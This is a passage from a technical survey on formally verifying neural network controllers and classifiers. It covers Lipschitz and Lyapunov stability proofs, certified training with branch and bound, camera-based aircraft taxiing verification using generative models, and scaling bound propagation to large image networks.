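Let x² measure the distance from equilibrium. Its change over one step, plus the quantity above, is

(0.5x + u)² − x² − u(u + x) = −0.75x²

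The added quantity is never negative, so x² falls by at least three quarters at every step. This proves stability for u = −0.9x and for every other controller with slopes in this range, including some with a Lipschitz constant of 1, which is twice the small-gain limit.

The Lipschitz bound u² ≤ L²x² contains only squares. The quadratic constraint also contains the product ux, whose sign shows whether the command pushes the state towards the equilibrium or away.

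For a neural network, slope restrictions on the individual neurons replace the single constraint on u, as in LipSDP. A semidefinite program then searches for multipliers and a quadratic measure of distance that together make the total negative. Like LipSDP, this program grows with the number of neurons.

### Very deep networks in a feedback loop

*Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (Wang, Seiler and colleagues, 2026) splits this large program into two linked parts. The plant and the network affect each other only through the network's input and output, so one quadratic inequality in those two quantities can link the parts. One part shows that the network satisfies the inequality, and the other shows that the loop is stable with any component that satisfies it. If the inequality contains no products of input and output, it can reduce to a Lipschitz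 bound, and the stability test then becomes the small-gain condition.

To save computation, the method takes the multipliers for all layers except the last from a fast Lipschitz estimator, such as a variant of ECLipsE. The remaining problem depends on the plant and the widths of the last two layers, but not on the network's depth. The method then adjusts the linking inequality and repeats the process for up to ten rounds.

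The plant has to be linear, but the loop can include an uncertain component, such as a thruster slightly stronger or weaker than its nominal value. Wang and colleagues compare two runs of the same system instead of measuring the distance from a fixed equilibrium, because a network's biases can shift the equilibrium or remove it. They prove that any two runs without disturbances converge to each other. They also bound the incremental gain, which limits how far the outputs of two runs can differ relative to the difference in their disturbances, so a smaller bound gives a stronger guarantee.

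The table compares the lowest bounds from each approach. The synthetic networks have 50 neurons in each layer.

| System | Full program | Split program | Small gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-state plant, 20 layers | 6.48 | 6.51 | 7.40 |
| One-state plant, 100 layers | out of memory | 6.49 | 7.35 |
| One-state plant, 5,000 layers | out of memory | 6.92 | 7.61 |
| Five-state plant, 20 layers | 7.76 | 7.91 | 9.82 |
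| Five-state plant, 100 layers | out of memory | 7.98 | 9.72 |
| Five-state plant, 5,000 layers | out of memory | 7.72 | 10.29 |
| Spacecraft docking | 1.15 | 1.23 | 1.79 |

The full program ran out of memory at 80 layers on a 16 GB laptop. On the synthetic networks that the full program could handle, the split program's best bounds were within 3% of the full program's, while the best small-gain bounds were 11% to 32% higher. At 5,000 layers, only the fastest Lipschitz estimators still worked, and ECLipsE itself took more than an hour. Wang and colleagues report that the split program takes about as long as the small-gain test, but they timed only a single check at the final bound, not the search for it.

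The bounds for the synthetic networks hardly change between 20 and 5,000 layers, so these networks probably have little effect on the control loop. The tests show that the method can process very deep networks, but they are weak evidence that it would give useful bounds for a deep controller that substantially affects the loop.

The small-gain results are also worse than they need to be. Multiplying both sides of a Lipschitz inequality by any positive number keeps it true, so a solver could choose the number that gives the lowest bound. The small-gain condition in the comparison fixes this number at 1. For the plant x' = 0.5x + d, where d is a disturbance, and a network that always outputs zero, the true gain from d to x is 2, but this condition can't certify a gain below 3. Some of the split program's advantage may therefore come from better scaling.

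The docking example uses the spacecraft physics from the ARCH-COMP task but a different controller, a standard linear one plus a network with two hidden layers of 256 neurons. Each thruster's strength can be off by up to 5%. The result bounds the effect of thrust disturbances on the spacecraft's motion. It doesn't prove that the spacecraft stays within the speed limit, which none of the four tools in ARCH-COMP could prove either.

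Convergence between runs does not guarantee that any of them settles. Wang and colleagues give a counterexample that alternates between two rules:

x' = 0.7x + b and x' = 0.6x + b

The distance between any two runs shrinks by at least 30% at every step. But with b = 1, every run ends up alternating between about 2.76 and 2.93. If one run settles, for example because the system has an equilibrium, all the others settle at the same point.

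### Lyapunov functions and regions of attraction

These proofs hold for every possible starting state, but motор limits often make such a guarantee impossible. Suppose the command for the unstable plant x' = 1.2x + u must stay between −1 and 1. From x = 6, even the strongest command moves the state to 1.2 × 6 − 1 = 6.2. No controller can bring the state back from beyond 5, so any guarantee must be limited to a region of starting states.

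The region of attraction is the set of starting states from which the system settles at the equilibrium. The usual way to prove that a set lies inside it is to find a Lyapunov function V, an energy-like function that is zero at the equilibrium and positive everywhere else. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, choose a box B around the equilibrium and a level ρ. The candidate region S, called a sublevel set, contains the states in B where V is below ρ. For every state x in S, with next state x', the proof needs two conditions:

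V(x') ≤ (1 − κ)V(x)

x' is in B

Here κ is a fixed number between 0 and 1 that sets how fast V must fall.

If both conditions hold, the next state is still in B and V is still below ρ there, so the next state is also in S and the same conditions apply again. V therefore shrinks by at least the fraction κ at every future step, and the system approaches the equilibrium. The verifier has to check only one step, but it must check that step from every state in S.

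For the plant with limited commands, take the controller u = −x, clipped to [−1, 1], and let V = |x|. When |x| ≤ 1, the next state is 0.2x. When x > 1, it is 1.2x − 1, which is at most 0.95x if x ≤ 4. The same holds for negative x by symmetry, so with κ = 0.05 and ρ = 4, the proof certifies the region between −4 and 4. The true region of attraction runs from −5 to 5. A smaller κ certifies more of it but guarantees only slower convergence.

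Earlier methods required V to fall everywhere in the box, even outside the region they later certified. If B runs from −6 to 6 in this example, the requirement fails because the state moves from 6 to 6.2. Yang and colleagues instead require each state in the box either to satisfy both conditions or to have V(x) ≥ ρ, which puts it outside S. When they trained a quadrotor controller under the older requirement, a search could always find states that violated it.

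Their formulation also lets S extend to the sides of the box. In an example with two state variables, every state that starts in a square of area 4 stays in the square and moves to its centre under the true dynamics. The older approach certifies only the circle that fits inside the square, which has an area of about 3.14.

### Checking the conditions with α,β-CROWN

Training can produce both V and the controller. Yang and colleagues build V to be zero at the equilibrium and positive everywhere else. It is either a quadratic function or the absolute difference between a network's outputs at the current state and at the equilibrium, plus a term that grows with distance from the equilibrium. The verifier then only has to check how V changes and whether the next state stays in the box.

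α,β-CROWN treats the controller, the plant and V as one long calculation and bounds the result over the box, splitting the ranges of the state variables where the bounds are too loose. A piece is settled once the bounds show that V is at least ρ throughout, or that both conditions hold throughout. To find the largest region it can certify, the method repeats the proof for different values of ρ, narrowing the range by halves.

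The pieces next to the equilibrium are the hardest to verify, because V is close to zero both before and after the step. In the example above, for states from 0 to some small h, interval arithmetic puts the next V as high as 0.2h and the current V as low as 0, so it can't show that V falls, however small h is. Linear bounds keep the dependence on x, so they compare 0.2x with 0.95x and prove the condition immediately. They fail on a piece from −h to h because |x| has a corner at zero. The verifier therefore has to split exactly at the equilibrium, and Yang and colleagues changed its splitting rule to favour such splits.

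If V is quadratic, even linear bounds can leave a small gap at the equilibrium. In a tutorial example, Li and colleagues allow a tolerance of 10⁻⁶. With κ = 0.1, the proof guarantees that V falls to about 10⁻⁵, but not that it reaches zero. For continuous-time systems, they leave out a small set around the equilibrium and prove that every trajectory from the larger region enters it. This proof also needs bounds on the gradient of V, which α,β-CROWN computes by writing out the chain rule as part of the calculation.

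Li and colleagues adapt the same approach to contraction, the property that trajectories within a region converge to each other. Unlike the method of Wang and colleagues, this works for nonlinear plants, but the verifier has to check pairs of nearby states, which doubles the number of dimensions. Li and colleagues also cover barrier functions, which prove that a system never leaves a safe set and can filter a controller's commands.

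### Training on bounds instead of examples

Yang and colleagues trained the controller and V together by searching for states that violate the conditions and adjusting the weights to remove the violations. The gradient-based search is fast but can't prove that no violations remain, so α,β-CROWN checks the finished networks. This training can produce a controller that has no violations anyone can find but whose bounds are too loose for a quick proof.

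*Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2024) presents CT-BaB, a method that trains on the bounds themselves. It divides the box into pieces and computes an upper bound on the violation in each. Every step of linear bound propagation is differentiable, so the usual training procedure can adjust the weights to lower these bounds. After each pass through the pieces, CT-BaB splits those where the conditions aren't yet proved. It also rewards a larger region S, since training could otherwise meet the conditions by shrinking S to almost nothing.

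Both groups used the same kinds of networks, so the comparison mostly reflects the training method. The shares below are of the boxes that Shi and colleagues list.

| System | State variables | Certified share, Yang | Certified share, CT-BaB | Proof time, Yang | Proof time, CT-BaB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, strong motor | 2 | 42% | 88% | 33 s | 1.8 s |
| Path tracking, larger steering limit | 2 | 51% | 58% | 39 s | 3.0 s |
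| Pendulum, angle sensor only | 4 | 27% | 52% | 94 s | 5.3 s |
| Planar quadrotor | 6 | 0.06% | 1.0% | 1.1 h | 49 s |
| Planar quadrotor with lidar | 8 | 0.0007% | 0.11% | 8.9 h | 0.8 h |

In the two tasks with limited sensors, a second network estimates the state from the sensor readings. The proof also has to cover the estimation error, which doubles the number of variables. The motor in the angle-sensor task is also too weak to hold the pendulum still more than about 19 degrees from upright.

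For the quadrotor with lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser beams, CT-BaB certified a region with 164 times the volume. In eight dimensions, a region needs to be only about 1.9 times as wide in each direction to produce that increase. The low shares have a similar explanation, because an ellipsoid that touches every side of an eight-dimensional box fills only 1.6% of it.

The controllers have only a few layers, with eight neurons in each hidden layer. The proofs still need a lot of computation because each extra state variable to split multiplies the number of pieces, as in the ARCH-COMP tasks. For the quadrotor with lidar, CT-BaB began training with 44,032 pieces and ended with 20 million, of which it could prove 94% without further splitting. Starting from those pieces, α,β-CROWN examined 2.7 billion in the final proof, or nearly a million per second. When it started from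 the undivided box instead, it had not finished after 12 hours.

Both groups name the number of dimensions as the main limitation. Better verifiers help somewhat. In the VNN-COMP report by Kaulen and colleagues, the developers of α,β-CROWN describe a new step that discards the already settled parts of a piece. They say it can cut the time needed to verify neural Lyapunov functions by more than half. That saving would offset the doubling in the number of pieces that comes from halving the range of one more state variable throughout the box.

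### What joint training gains and costs

Verifying a finished controller requires finding a Lyapunov function for it. Even if the controller is stable, there may be no suitable function of the chosen form, or the verifier's bounds may be too loose to prove that one works. Joint training avoids this because it can change the controller as well as V.

This is a good argument for joint training, but the comparison between the two groups doesn't test it, because both trained the controller and V together. Their results show the benefit of training on bounds instead of individual states. This agrees with the result from the ARCH-COMP navigation task, where set-based training made a controller much faster to verify.

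Training on bounds was faster than training by searching for violations on the two systems with two state variables, but slower on the three larger ones. For the quadrotor with lidar, training time rose from 7.5 minutes to 2 hours, but the total time including the proof fell from 9 hours to 2.8 hours. For the quadrotor whose controller receives the full state, the total rose from 1.2 hours to 1.5 hours.

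How much certification reduces control performance is unknown. Neither group measured how much energy its controllers use, or how quickly they settle compared with controllers trained without a certificate. Some loss is plausible, because Yang and colleagues penalise large weights to lower the networks' Lipschitz constants, which discourages sharp reactions. Shi and colleagues also note that demanding a larger certified region makes training harder. But the controllers can do more than the certificates guarantee. In simulations by Yang and colleagues, they also stabilised the pendulum and the quadrotor from many states outside the certified regions.

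### Disturbances and mistakes

The guarantee has no time limit, but it holds only for the mathematical model. Both groups used discrete-time models with steps of 0.01 or 0.05 seconds. They also assumed that nothing disturbs the system after it starts, but gusts of wind can hit a real quadrotor at any time.

Li and colleagues show how to include disturbances of limited size. In the earlier example with limited commands, suppose a disturbance of up to 0.1 is added to the state at every step. The distance from equilibrium after each step is then at most 0.95 times the previous distance plus 0.1. A state that starts within 4 of the equilibrium stays within 4, and the bound on its distance approaches 0.1/0.05 = 2. The proof therefore still guarantees that the state stays in the region, but no longer that it converges to the equilibrium. With disturbances of up to 0.3, the distance can grow from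 just under 4 to about 4.1 and then keep growing, so the region is no longer safe.

A mistake in the code can also undermine a certificate. Yang and colleagues found one in an earlier method by Wu and colleagues, in the proof for a simplified vertical-takeoff aircraft with six state variables. The proof was meant to leave out a small box around the equilibrium, where every variable is within 0.1 of zero. The code instead left out every state in which at least one variable is within 0.1 of zero. With each variable between −1 and 1, this skips about 47% of the states, including every one in which the aircraft is level. After the fix, Wu and colleagues' method could no longer train a controller for this aircraft. CT-BaB later trained one, and the proof took 16 seconds.

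## Taxiing an aircraft by camera

A controller that steers an aircraft by camera receives pixels instead of measured positions, speeds or angles. The aircraft's safety still depends on its position and heading, but no formula gives the images that can occur at a given position and heading.

The best-known example is TaxiNet, a network that estimates from a camera image how far an aircraft is from the centreline and at what angle it is pointing. *Filtering Framework for Aircraft Localization During Taxiing Using Semantic Segmentation* (2026) points out that these estimates are relative to the centreline and don't give the aircraft's position on the airport. A proof about such a network can therefore show that the aircraft follows a line, but not that the line is the correct one.

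Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, verified a small network for this task. (The lead author is Sydney Katz, not the Guy Katz who developed Reluplex.) In their simulation, a Cessna 208B with a camera on its right wing taxis along a runway at 5 metres per second. The network estimates the aircraft's offset p from the centreline in metres and its heading error θ in degrees. A fixed rule turns the two estimates into a steering angle:

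φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ

If the aircraft is 5 metres to one side of the centreline and parallel to it, correct estimates give a steering angle of 3.7 degrees back towards the centre.

### Why pixel ranges describe the wrong images

The network's input is a greyscale image of 8 × 16 pixels, reduced from a colour image of 200 × 360. Splitting the range of each of its 128 pixels in half would still give 2^128 (about 3 × 10^38) boxes, and most of them would contain only images that look nothing like a runway.

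The usual way to avoid this is a pixel ball, which starts from one image and lets every pixel change by up to a fixed amount ε. It is easy to define and most verifiers accept it, but it poorly represents how a scene changes. Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1 and a skid mark turns two white pixels black. A ball that includes this change needs ε = 1, which means it contains every possible image. A ball with ε = 0.05 leaves out the skid mark but includes patterns of speckle that a working camera is unlikely to produce. Each ball is also built around an image from a single position, so it doesn't describe what the camera sees as the aircraft moves.

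Researchers had already searched for sequences of pixel noise that would steer this aircraft off the runway. Katz and colleagues object that this kind of search gives no guarantee and misses changes such as different lighting or skid marks.

Pixel ranges can be derived from real camera movements, but only from tiny ones. The MetaRoom test set in VNN-COMP, which Ladner and colleagues describe, uses a detailed 3D model of indoor scenes to find the lowest and highest value of each pixel as the camera moves. In 2026, α,β-CROWN settled 99 of its 100 instances, 93 of them with proofs. But the movements are on the order of a hundredth of a millimetre, a distance the taxiing aircraft covers in two millionths of a second.

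### A generator in place of the camera

Katz and colleagues trained a second network to produce the images. They first collected 10,000 pictures from the flight simulator X-Plane 11, at random offsets of up to 11 metres and headings of up to 30 degrees. They then trained a conditional generative adversarial network (cGAN), which consists of a generator and a discriminator. The generator receives p, θ and two random numbers, called latent variables, and produces an image. The discriminator learns to tell these images from the simulator's pictures, and the generator learns to produce images that the discriminator misclassifies. The latent variables account for differences between images that p and θ don't determine, such as whether a dash of the centreline is in view.

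This generator had a type of layer that most verifiers could not handle at the time, so Katz and colleagues trained a plain ReLU network with four hidden layers of 256 neurons to imitate it. They connected its output to the controller's input. The joined network has only four inputs, p, θ and the two latent variables, and the image is an intermediate layer. Existing tools can bound the joined network's output over a box of inputs, as they can for a collision-avoidance network.

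The closed-loop analysis divides the range of offsets and headings into 128 × 128 = 16,384 cells. For each cell, a branch-and-bound search finds the lowest and highest steering angle over every state in the cell and every value of the latent variables from −0.8 to 0.8. The equations of motion then give the cells that the aircraft can reach in the next step:

p' = p + 5Δt sin θ

θ' = θ + Δt tan φ

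Here Δt is the length of the step and θ is in radians. The speed of 5 doesn't appear in the second equation because it cancels with the distance between the front and back wheels, which is also 5 metres.

The analysis proved two properties for the images that the generator can produce. The first is that the aircraft never leaves the runway, which extends 10 metres to each side of the centreline, if it starts there with a reasonably small heading error. The result is inconclusive if the aircraft starts near the edge and points away from the centre, probably because it can't always turn in time. The second property is that the aircraft moves towards the centre. If it starts at any offset within 10 metres and any heading within 10 degrees, the set of cells it can reach shrinks and stops changing after 16 seconds. The aircraft can't leave this final set, so the guarantee has no time limit.

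### How well the generator matches the pictures

A proof about generated images applies to the aircraft only if the generator can produce what the camera will see. To measure this, Katz and colleagues searched the latent variables for the generated image closest to each training picture at the same position and heading. The search is an optimisation over a network's inputs, so a verifier can solve it to a known accuracy. The generator's recall is the share of pictures with a generated image within a chosen distance.

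One version of the simplified generator, trained directly against the discriminator, produced only views of the gaps between the centreline dashes, and this fault showed up as clearly lower recall. For the generator used in the proof, the worst match was an image in which the runway's edge line had a slightly different angle.

Recall is limited evidence, though. Katz and colleagues computed it on their training images, all from one 200-metre stretch of a simulated runway, and they leave other weather and times of day to future work. The distance is also measured between pixels, and a small difference in pixels can still change the controller's estimate.

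A Lipschitz bound on the controller's network could close that last gap. With a constant of 20 metres per unit of pixel distance, for example, a mismatch of 0.1 changes the estimated offset by at most 2 metres. Widening the steering range in each cell to allow for this could extend the proof to every picture within that distance of a generated image for the same state. The proof that the aircraft stays on the runway would still hold with the wider ranges only if the constant and the distance were small enough. Katz and colleagues list combining generated images with pixel noise as future work.

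### Tighter reachable sets

The original analysis loses the correlation between the heading and the steering angle, as interval arithmetic did for the simple vehicle. Cai, Fan and Bak (2024) removed this source of error in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* by analysing the generator, the controller and the equations of motion as one function.

They first added the equations of motion to the network as an extra layer and ran α,β-CROWN. This failed because the initial bounds on the steering angle extended past 90 degrees, and the tangent is infinite at 90 degrees. They then used nnenum, which computes the network's exact set of outputs as a collection of flat-faced sets and records which inputs produce each one.

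A second error comes from rounding the reachable set up to whole cells after every step. Cai and colleagues reduced this error by unrolling, which joins two control steps into one larger network and rounds only after the second. Each extra step needs two latent variables of its own, because the scene may have changed.

| Method | Cells reachable from one cell after two steps | Cells in the final set | Computing time |
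|---|---|---|---|
| Original method | 55 | 661 | – |
| Combined, one step | 40 | 383 | 51 hours |
| Combined, two steps | 25 | 240 | 3,955 hours |

The times are summed over all the cells and across several machines. Neither paper gives a time for the original method. Unrolling a second step made the final set 37% smaller but took 77 times as long.

The older method was already tight enough for the original task, but the extra precision matters when the task is harder. With cells twice as wide in both directions, only the two-step method could prove that the aircraft stays on the runway. With a less thoroughly trained controller, both new methods could prove this, but the older one could not.

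Cai and colleagues also did the original analysis of the braking car, which CLIPPER's developers later followed up. The car uses images of 32 × 32 pixels to brake for a stationary vehicle. The one-step method could not prove any cell safe, even for a barely moving car 60 metres away. Such a car moves at most 1.5 centimetres in one control step of 0.05 seconds, but that can take it into the next cell, which is 60 centimetres wide. The method then assumes the car could be anywhere in that cell, including at the far side. After 99 such steps, or about five seconds, the computed set reaches the obstacle, although the real car has moved at most 1.5 metres.

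Three-step unrolling proved 2,669 cells safe, and simulations found collisions from 3,463 others, leaving 3,868 undecided. Reducing the controller's rate from 20 to 5 actions a second cut the undecided share from 38.7% to 3.5%, because the method rounded less often. It also made the braking slightly worse, and the number of cells with simulated collisions rose by 4.4%.

### Larger generators

Two test sets in VNN-COMP come from this line of work. LinearizeNN uses the joined taxiing network, which has 203,000 parameters and four inputs. The aim is to replace the network with simple linear models, one for each region of states, plus a margin for the error. The closed-loop analysis can use these models if the network's output stays within the margin, and each instance checks this for one region.

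In 2026, nine programs settled all 60 instances, with 59 proofs and one counterexample. SuperSimple, which doesn't branch, proved only 14 of the 59.

The cGAN test set is harder. Its networks have between 500,000 and 68 million parameters, and some include transformer layers. The five inputs are the distance to a vehicle ahead and four latent variables. A generator produces an image of the vehicle, up to 64 × 64 pixels, and a second network estimates the distance from the image. Each instance limits the inputs to small ranges, and the task is to determine whether the estimate stays within a slightly wider range around the true distance.

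α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck each settled 20 of the 21 instances, with eight proofs and 12 counterexamples. NeuralSAT managed four proofs, and CORA and NNV none. The best verifiers can therefore handle generators hundreds of times larger than the one for taxiing, at least for small input ranges and a single image. A closed-loop analysis needs such bounds for thousands of cells. Cai and colleagues' version of the braking system with transformer layers took about 3,600 hours with three-step unrolling, compared with 374 hours for a convolutional version.

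### What the latent variables stand for

In a cGAN, the latent variables have no physical meaning. Katz and colleagues limited them to between −0.8 and 0.8 because the generator often produced flawed images near −1 and 1. Nobody can say which lighting or runway markings that range includes, so the certificate doesn't show when it applies.

Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, removed the latent variables, so their generator produces one image for each state. They also trained the generator so that the controller responds to its images as it does to the real ones, since most of the background has no effect on the command. In four simulated tasks, the computed ranges for the safety margin were 1.9 to 69 times narrower than with a cGAN. But the proof covers only one appearance of the scene at each position. The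 training also reduces the average difference between the commands for generated and real images, but a guarantee for the simulated camera would need a limit on the largest difference.

In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) kept the latent variables but made each one represent a physical quantity, such as lighting. A simulator records these quantities with every training image, and the generator learns how they change the image. This makes it possible to state the range of conditions a certificate covers. For both taxiing and braking, the generator reproduced images outside its training set more faithfully than cGANs with up to 130 times as many parameters.

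They also combined several kinds of analysis, including splitting, unrolling and working backwards from a collision. The combined analysis settled every cell of the braking task with the original cGAN, including those Cai and colleagues had left undecided. With the new generator, it settled more than 80% of the states in a colour version of the task. They did not run it on the taxiing aircraft.

### Bounding the error instead of the image

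A proof can also leave out the images and assume only a limit on how wrong the estimates can be. The steering rule shows why the size of the error matters. The aircraft settles where the steering angle is zero and it is parallel to the centreline. If the estimated offset is always too high by a metres and the estimated heading by b degrees, this happens at

p = −a − 0.59b

Constant errors of 5 metres and 9 degrees would therefore take the aircraft 10.3 metres from the centreline, just off the runway.

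Errors that change over time could be worse. Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, compute the worst case by working backwards in time. For every state x and time t, they define a value V(x, t), the smallest distance to the runway's edge from then until the end if the errors are always as harmful as possible. In small time steps, the rule is

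V(x, t) = the smaller of the present distance to the edge and the lowest V(x', t + Δt) that any allowed error can cause

where x' is the next state. The aircraft is safe from x if V is positive. Hamilton-Jacobi analysis solves the continuous-time version of this rule on a grid of states. Since the steering angle always changes in the same direction as an estimate rises, the most harmful error is at one end of its range, and the calculation needs no loose bound on the controller.

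Each calculation covered 20 seconds on a grid of about a million states and took at most two seconds on a graphics processor. It is fast because it doesn't involve the perception network, but, as with splitting, the amount of computation rises steeply with the number of state variables. The solver also approximates V between grid points and, unlike a sound set-based tool, doesn't bound its own numerical error.

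Lin and colleagues ran the perception network on simulated test images and chose error limits that contain a given share of the observed errors. An aircraft that starts on the centreline and points straight ahead is safe when the limits contain up to 99.68% of those errors. At 99.7%, it is no longer safe with the original steering rule, but it is safe with other choices of the rule's two coefficients.

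The 99.68% figure describes errors on individual images, not the probability that the aircraft stays on the runway. In Cai and colleagues' model, the controller processes one image per second. If each image had an independent 0.32% chance of an error beyond the limits, the chance of at least one such error in 20 images would be about 6%. One such error would not necessarily take the aircraft off the runway, but the proof would no longer apply. Real errors are also unlikely to be independent, since a shadow that causes an error in one image will probably still be there in the next.

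This proof holds for any image on which the errors stay within the limits, whatever the weather. A generator-based proof covers a fixed set of images and needs no assumption about the errors on them. Neither proof shows that images from a real camera meet its condition, and the evidence for both comes from the same flight simulator.

### Checking images during use

A monitor can check each image as it arrives and stop the aircraft if the image looks unfamiliar. Stopping is usually safe on the ground, so such checks suit taxiing better than flight. Cofer and colleagues worked on runtime assurance for a taxiing aircraft in 2020. The braking task comes from a 2020 paper by Cai and Koutsoukos on detecting unfamiliar inputs in real time.

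This kind of check can catch fog, a dirty lens or a failed camera, none of which the generator has learned to produce. It is less reliable when an image is familiar but misleading. If a second painted line runs parallel to the centreline, the image may look like one normally taken from several metres to one side. It then resembles the training images, but the estimated offset is wrong. The recall measure avoids this problem because it compares images from the same position, but during use the aircraft doesn't know its position. Comparing the estimate with an independent measurement, such as one from satellite navigation, could reveal the error.

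Another method, conformal prediction, gives a measure of uncertainty with each estimate. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) applies it to simulated taxiing, using a network that sorts colour images of 240 × 320 pixels into 15 combinations of offset and heading. The method uses images with known answers to turn each estimate into a set of combinations that contains the true one with a chosen probability. A safety filter can then allow only actions that are safe for every combination in the set. The probability is an average over images like those with known answers, so in unfamiliar weather the set may miss the true combination more often than the chosen probability implies.

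## Image classifiers: bounds at millions of parameters and more

The taxiing network receives 128 pixel values, but its proof needs only four inputs because a generator produces the image from them. Image classifiers, which sort pictures into categories, receive thousands of values and can have more than 100 million parameters. A car or robot that steers by camera may need a network of similar size, so classifiers show how far the bounds can scale.

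A verifier can analyse a trained network, or the designer can build one from layers that guarantee a small Lipschitz constant.

### Parameters and inputs

VGG-16, the largest network in VNN-COMP, has 138 million parameters and classifies colour photographs into the 1,000 categories of ImageNet. Each photograph has 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values per pixel, for a total of 150,528 inputs. The test set has 18 properties. For each one, the verifier must determine whether the classification can change when part of an image varies, from a single pixel up to all 150,528 values.

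Kaulen and colleagues report that in 2025 α,β-CROWN settled all 18, proving 17 and finding a counterexample to the other. nnenum proved 14, PyRAT 13 and NNV none. The description of the test set doesn't give the size of the changes, so the result shows that verifiers can process a network this large, but not how much noise the proofs cover.

Some much smaller networks gave α,β-CROWN more trouble:

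| Test set | Parameters | Inputs | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| TLLVerifyBench | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 32 of 32 |
| NN4Sys | 33,000 to 37 million | 1 to 308 | 194 of 194 |
| VGG-16 | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 of 18 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 175 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 129 of 200 |

These shares also depend on the size of the input regions and on the time limits, which differ between test sets. But the shares still show that the number of parameters alone doesn't determine whether a proof succeeds.

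One reason is that having more parameters does not by itself loosen the bounds. About three quarters of VGG-16's parameters are in a single weight matrix, and linear bound propagation handles a matrix exactly. A large matrix takes more time and memory, but the looseness comes from neurons whose inputs could be either positive or negative.

Changing one pixel leaves the signs of most neurons fixed. VGG-16's first layer has 64 filters that each cover 3 × 3 pixels, so one pixel affects at most 9 × 64 = 576 of the layer's 3.2 million neurons. The affected area grows in later layers, but many neurons there stay clearly positive or clearly negative when the change is small.

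### Why bounds loosen with depth and input size

If an undecided neuron's input lies between −a and a, the upper line of the triangle relaxation has height a/2 at zero, where the true output is 0. The possible error therefore grows with the width of the range.

Letting more inputs vary widens these ranges. For a neuron that adds up 100 inputs, each with a weight of 0.1, the sum can change by 0.1ε if one input can change by ε, and by 10ε if all 100 can. Wider ranges leave more neurons undecided and allow a larger error at each one.

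Depth makes this worse because a neuron in the next layer receives many of these errors at once. The bounds have to allow for the worst combination, even if no single image produces it. The next layer's ranges are therefore too wide, so more of its neurons are undecided and add further errors.

This can happen quickly with plain intervals. A 64 × 64 matrix with entries of 1/8 and −1/8 can be arranged so that applying it twice returns the original input. Interval arithmetic makes every range eight times as wide each time, so the ranges are 64 times too wide after two layers. This is the wrapping effect from the vehicle models, in 64 dimensions instead of two. Linear bounds would cancel the two matrices exactly if there were nothing between them, but undecided ReLUs there prevent a full cancellation.

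Branch and bound can remove the errors by splitting on undecided neurons. But a large image network may have thousands of them, and each bound takes longer to compute, so the verifier can explore fewer branches before its time runs out.

### SDP-CROWN: bounds for a ball instead of a box

Bound propagation is especially loose when the input region is a Euclidean ball, the set of all images within a given distance of one image. In *SDP-CROWN*, Chiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) trace this to the way CROWN builds its linear bounds from a separate range for each neuron, which amounts to enclosing the ball in a box. With n inputs, the corners of the box are √n times as far from the centre as the surface of the ball.

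Consider the function −ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₂) for inputs within a distance of 1 from zero. Since ReLU(x) = (x + |x|)/2, the function equals

−(x₁ + x₂)/2 − (|x₁| + |x₂|)/2

The first part is linear, so a linear lower bound needs only a limit on |x₁| + |x₂|. That limit is 2 over the box, where both inputs can reach 1 at once, and √2 over the ball, where they can't. For the function over the ball, the box's limit gives a lower bound of −1.71, while the ball's limit gives −1.41, which is the true minimum. With n inputs, the limits are n for the box and √n for the ball, so using the box makes this term up to √n times too large.

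A semidefinite program can represent the ball directly, but it usually needs about n² extra variables for a layer of n neurons, and its computing time grows with the cube of the size. SDP-CROWN uses the same kind of program to derive a formula for the linear bound, with one adjustable number per layer. α-CROWN can then optimise that number along with the slopes it already optimises.

Chiu and colleagues tested the method on 200 images per network. The networks classify either MNIST digits or CIFAR-10 images, which are small colour photographs in ten categories. The table gives the share of images that each method proved safe, and an upper limit on that share from a search for misclassified images within the same radius.

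| Network and radius | Upper limit | SDP-CROWN | Product of norms | α-CROWN | β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST, 1.0 | 54% | 32.5% | 29% | 1.5% | 36% |
| ConvLarge, MNIST, 0.3 | 84% | 79.5% | 77% | 0% | 0% |
| CNN-B, CIFAR-10, 24/255 | 59.5% | 49.5% | 33% | 0% | 3% |
| ConvLarge, CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 72.5% | 63.5% | 47.5% | 2.5% | 5% |

The CIFAR-10 version of ConvLarge has 2.47 million parameters and about 65,000 neurons. SDP-CROWN took 73 seconds per image on it, compared with 289 for β-CROWN. On the small fully connected network, SDP-CROWN did worse than β-CROWN. A full semidefinite program proved 53% of the images safe on that network, almost the upper limit, but it took about 18 minutes per image and was too slow to run on any of the other networks.

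The product of the layers' norms, usually the loosest of all bounds, beat α-CROWN on every network, partly because Chiu and colleagues retrained the networks to have a small product bound. The results show how much a network's training affects what a verifier can prove, so SDP-CROWN may not prove much about an ordinary classifier.

### The margin certificate

If the Lipschitz constant is known and small, certifying an image takes one run of the network and one division. The margin is the difference between the highest score and the next highest. Suppose the vector of scores has Lipschitz constant L, so moving the image a distance d moves the vector by at most L·d. The margin shrinks fastest if the highest score falls and a rival's score rises by the same amount. Moving the vector a distance of 1 in that direction changes each of the two scores by 1/√2, so their difference changes by 2/√2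 = √2.

The margin can therefore shrink by at most √2·L·d, and the classification can't change within the radius

r = margin / (√2·L)

With L = 1 and scores of 3.0 and 1.6, the margin is 1.4 and the radius is 0.99. If the bound on L is 10, the radius is 0.099. Multiplying all the scores by ten doesn't increase the radius, because it also multiplies L by ten. If L bounds the change in the margin itself, as in the check described at the start, the radius is the margin divided by L, without the √2.

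Certified accuracy at a given radius is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and whose r is at least that radius. Clean accuracy is the share it classifies correctly, certified or not.

### Layers that preserve distance

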